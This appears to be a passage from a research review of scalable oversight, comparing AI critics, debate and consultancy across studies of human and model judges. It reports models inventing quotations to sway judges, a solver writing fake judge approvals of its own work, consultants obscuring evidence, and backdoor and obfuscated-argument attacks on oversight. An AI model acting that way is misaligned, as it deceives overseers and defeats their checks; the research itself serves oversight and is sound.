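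Designers call features that force people to reflect "cognitive forcing functions." *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people writing with AI plans and drafts that sometimes contained planted errors. Only some of the differences in over-reliance between the designs were statistically significant. The study also measured how often people doubted drafts that had nothing wrong with them, a sensible check because people will catch more errors if a feature simply makes them more suspicious.

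Presenting the case for both answers is promising when the main worry is a missed error, but Recchia and colleagues saw that benefit only in an exploratory analysis. The equivalent for a critic would be to show a defense of the answer next to the critique. Recchia and colleagues also tested AI-written research questions, which did not help and lowered accuracy from 74% to 72% in the first group of participants. In the first experiment, telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

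Xu and colleagues divided each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined the results. On questions that required looking up several separate facts, people's accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On conversations with deceptive AI assistants, the method failed every time. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person who sees only the parts a model has selected cannot correct a mistake in the selection, and neither can an evaluator who reads only the passages a critic has quoted.

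### Critics of different strengths

No human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the strength of the critic while keeping the answers, evaluators and form of help the same. Jain et al., Irons et al. and Xu et al. varied how they presented the help, but each team used only one model to produce it. Dong et al. ran their judge on a second model, but the experts saw only the first model's comments.

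Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in their first experiment and the stronger GPT-4 in their second. Because they chose questions on which each model would be right 75% of the time, the two experiments don't test the effect of model strength. They also changed the participants, the time allowed and access to the internet. The closest test of model strength is still Tufano and colleagues' 2024 comparison of ordinary GPT-4 code reviews with perfect ones, which the researchers wrote themselves.

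These studies therefore can't show whether people would be better or worse at judging a stronger critic's claims. Xu and colleagues' adoption rates of 77% and 61% come from one model that suggested answers, and the gap between them might be wider or narrower with a stronger model that gave critiques.

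## When the critic is far stronger than the judge

Researchers have varied the strength of AI advisers more in debate experiments than in critic experiments, usually with a weaker language model as the judge. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, while in consultancy a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time.

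A critic resembles a debater when the evaluator also has a good explanation of why the answer is right. When there is no such explanation, or the evaluator can't follow it, the critic is more like a consultant who always argues that the answer is wrong.

### Stronger debaters helped and stronger consultants misled

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. A program marked the quotations that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

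| Help | People's accuracy | Model judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models. They strengthened some by having the model write up to 32 drafts of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one, and others by having the model revise its arguments after criticism. They rated each debater by how often a judge chose its side.

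The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. All the debaters argued better for right answers than for wrong ones, and this advantage grew with their persuasiveness. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because picking the best of many drafts helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so they had more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones.

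The choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than the number of drafts did, so the results are partly evidence about scale, though the models also differed in training. The comparison across adviser strengths used a model as the judge. The human results in the table come from one strong adviser, GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 drafts.

People's mistakes suggest why the two methods respond differently to stronger models. In debates, people usually went wrong because the honest debater chose weak quotations, which a better debater could correct. In consultancies, they usually went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer, and a better consultant may make those quotations harder to get. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier experiment with human consultants, where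 many judges went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

### What hidden evidence contributes

The judges in this experiment needed the debaters to tell them what was in the story. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, leaving only the arguments, the model judge became less accurate. It was more accurate with only the quotations than with both. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence it lacked, and the arguments around that evidence helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

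An evaluator with a critic can usually see the whole answer, and often the source as well. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions. For some sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. For others, on subjects such as mathematics, code and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges were more accurate with debate in both cases.

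Compared with no help at all, the gains were smaller and less consistent. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did better still if they could simply read the article. When nothing was hidden from the judge in the text-only tasks, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Effect of debate between Gemini Pro 1.5 models, compared with answering alone |
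|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Less accurate |

Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging models no stronger than itself. The debaters' strength also mattered less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate when the judges couldn't see the article, and had little effect when they could.

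Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. This is closer to ordinary use, since developers don't normally tell a model to defend an answer it considers wrong. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued the other side, they were much better at noticing wrong choices but somewhat more likely to reject right ones. Developers face the same tradeoff between catching errors and raising false alarms when they use a critic.

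### One critique, five pairs of models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran an experiment much closer to the use of a critic. A strong model wrote a solution. The same model, as critic, then decided whether to agree or disagree with the solution. The model made its case in both roles over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution without a critic. The judge could always see the full problem and solution.

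The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. They scored judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, $FP$ the times it gave it wrongly, and $FN$ the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100.

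| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solver's success alone | Judge's success alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
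| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic gave the judges something specific to look at, such as an input on which the program failed or an example grid that didn't fit the proposed rule.

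A large gap in problem-solving ability did not guarantee that debate would help. Debate helped the two Qwen3.5 models in the first row, which were 8.5 points apart, but not the models in the last row, which were 13.2 points apart. It helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge working alone. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equal at this.

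Elasky and colleagues also tested a narrower gap by giving the first pairing's transcripts to a 122-billion-parameter judge, as large as the critic. Without a critic, this judge's macro-F1 was 80.5, compared with 69.2 for the smaller judge. With the critic, both judges scored about 83 or 84, so debate raised the smaller judge's score by 14.0 points and the larger judge's by 3.3.

#### Checking the critic or copying it

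Elasky and colleagues argue that the judge must also treat the critique as a claim to check. They read samples of the judges' reasoning and counted how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own checking. The share was 91 to 100% where debate helped. Where debate didn't help, adding a critic made judges check less. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate, and the judge often just summarized the critic's opinion.

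It is less clear that the checking caused the gains. In the three successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. In the other two, copying would have gained almost nothing because the critic was no better than the judge. The critic's advantage, or lack of one, could therefore explain all five results. The researchers had no pairing of a better critic with a judge that did not check, so they could not tell whether checking matters.

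Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. All the judges were models, and people may not behave like either group of models, given how readily they accept explanations from an AI.

#### How much of the debate was necessary

A single critique provided most of the benefit. When judges saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, they scored about as well as they did with the full debate and gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time in the three successful pairings. Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended another solution, did not produce a similar gain on code. The benefit apparently came from the independent check more than from the additional text or computation.

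The gain depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judge. Simpler instructions cut the gain in the first pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3, because they improved the judge's performance without a critic. Under the original instructions, the judge had tended to invent counterexamples to correct programs. Some of a strong critic's apparent help may therefore make up for poor instructions to the judge.

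### Debate with people as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both people and AI models judge arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology. One was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or dealt only with exploratory research. Each person answered a question before and after seeing a single debate or consultancy.

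People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, which left it more room to improve and may explain part of its gain. Its final accuracy was far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where judges could rely on verified quotations.

Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. As with Gemma 7B in the 2024 experiments, strong advisers did not help Gemma-3-4B, probably because it was too weak to weigh their arguments.

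The contrast between people and models is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Most of the larger models answered over 80% of the questions correctly before debate, so they had less room to improve. The researchers then instructed models to start from a true or false belief about the topic, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%. In that setting, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7. The results still give reason not to treat any one model judge as a substitute for people.

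Carro and colleagues used only one model to argue the cases, so they could not test whether a stronger or weaker one would have helped people more.

### A curve for oversight skill

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as both sides become more capable. They set up games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo is the system that chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

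$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

The researchers then compared skill at each game with general capability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They proposed that skill $E$ depends on general capability $g$ in three stages:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

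Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play properly and small improvements make no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, skill rises steadily at a rate $\alpha$ that depends on the game. Above $g_2$, further capability brings no benefit.

They found all three stages in a simple game where players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by moving to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. Weak models wrote programs that played badly, better ones wrote programs that played well, and a model that had found the winning strategy could not improve on it. Critics may improve in a similar way on easy tasks until they find every flaw, but they may not be able to reach that limit on open-ended work.

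#### What the debate result assumes

In the debate game, judges improved with general capability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat, probably because a more capable debater argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one. If the same held for human judges, whose abilities don't grow with the models, stronger debaters would neither help nor harm them. The evidence is limited, since the researchers used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset the judges hardly improved either.

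Engels and colleagues also estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the final model was 400 general Elo points above the first trusted judge. This is a calculation, not a measured success rate. It imagines a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. If $p_j$ is the chance of success at step $j$, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

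$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

The researchers chose the number of steps that made $P$ as high as possible. They assumed that every model lay exactly on the fitted lines and that skill never leveled off. They also multiplied the probabilities, which treats the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make later ones more likely. The models in the experiments spanned only 274 general Elo points, so none of them were 400 points apart.

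Debate's estimated success rate of 51.7% is also barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimated rates for the three other games were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but random play almost never succeeds in those games, so debate's higher figure doesn't show that it is a better method.

One of those games involved inserting and detecting backdoors in code, meaning hidden changes that make a program fail on a chosen input. The attackers' skill rose faster with general capability than the overseers' did, but this is weaker evidence against larger critics than it seems. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and those that worked were no harder to detect than weaker models' working backdoors.

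### Persuasion may outgrow checking

As a critic gets stronger, its persuasiveness could grow faster than its claims become easier to check. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which arguing for a true answer rather than a false one gave models less of a persuasive advantage than it gave people. The researchers suggest that the models' advantage could shrink further as they become more persuasive.

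In the same study, models were equally persuasive for true and false answers when the listener had little confidence. False answers were less persuasive only when the listener was already confident of the truth. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People who turn to a critic are also likely to be unsure, so they may lack the knowledge that would protect them from a false critique.

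Training can make a critic more deceptive without making it larger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticize its own solutions, with a weaker, fixed model as judge. The solver received more reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic received more when the judge rejected it. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward always favored objecting. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

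In early tests with no length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to short verdicts, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the solver had misread the question.

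Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could learn to be convincing when it was right. Given the true answers during training, it soon learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent to provide useful feedback. A critic can therefore be much better than its judge at recognizing correct solutions and still struggle to convince it.

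### Opposing critics and text that people can check

One response is to have another model answer the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, letting the solver reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable and the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The solver sometimes argued poorly, using capital letters and accusing the critic of dishonesty, but the judge did pay more attention to the mathematics.

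Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from replies, and neither did Kenton and colleagues with their normal judge. This is probably because a reply helps most when the critique is misleading and the judge can't detect that alone. Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trained against the judge and rarely invented objections. A developer has more reason to include a reply if it trains its critic to persuade evaluators, or if its evaluators know little about the subject.

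Training against a critic helped even with the normal judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the judge's voice approving its own work, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The judge was again a model, and the tasks had definite answers, so it is uncertain how far these results would apply to people judging open-ended work.

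Developers can also train models to write text that a weaker reader can check. Elasky and colleagues describe prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a small model can evaluate. A developer could train critics this way, rewarding a critique only if a weaker model can confirm it. Such a critic might leave out real flaws that are hard to explain. Elasky and colleagues also note that these games aim for readable reasoning, which is not the same as a true conclusion.

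*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the stronger models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points a judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. A critic and an answer model could similarly narrow a dispute about a program to whether it handles an empty list, which a person could test. The method relies on the two models finding the point that matters.

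### Errors that no one can locate

Some arguments, like the one about the factors of RSA-2048, can't be reduced to a checkable point because neither side knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. They had no solution at the time and thought the problem might limit what debate could achieve.

A debate that works by repeated division shows the problem most clearly. The answer model splits its argument into smaller claims, the critic chooses one to dispute, and they keep dividing the disputed claim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge. A dishonest answer model can choose ten claims, one of them false, so that neither it nor the critic can tell which one is false. The critic then has to guess, and it finds the false claim one time in ten. If this happens at three successive levels, the critic reaches the actual error one time in a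 thousand.

Debaters can't avoid this by showing the person every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation short enough for an AI to judge may become impossibly long when written out in steps a person can judge. Debaters have to choose a path through those steps, and a wrong choice leads the person to a sound part of the argument.

A larger critic would find some errors that a smaller one could not. But the answer model can grow too, and it can benefit from an error without being able to locate it. Making both models larger by the same amount therefore doesn't guarantee that the critic catches up.

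In the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed, the critic only gives the probability that each claim is true, so it doesn't have to guess which one is false. If one of ten claims is false and neither model can tell which, the critic can give each a 90% chance of being true. The answer model has to dispute one of these figures, but it gains nothing on average because it doesn't know which claim is false.

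However, the evaluator gets less information to act on. A critique of the /safedir function shows a programmer which path to try, but a 90% probability for each of ten claims gives only a reason for doubt, with no indication of where to look.
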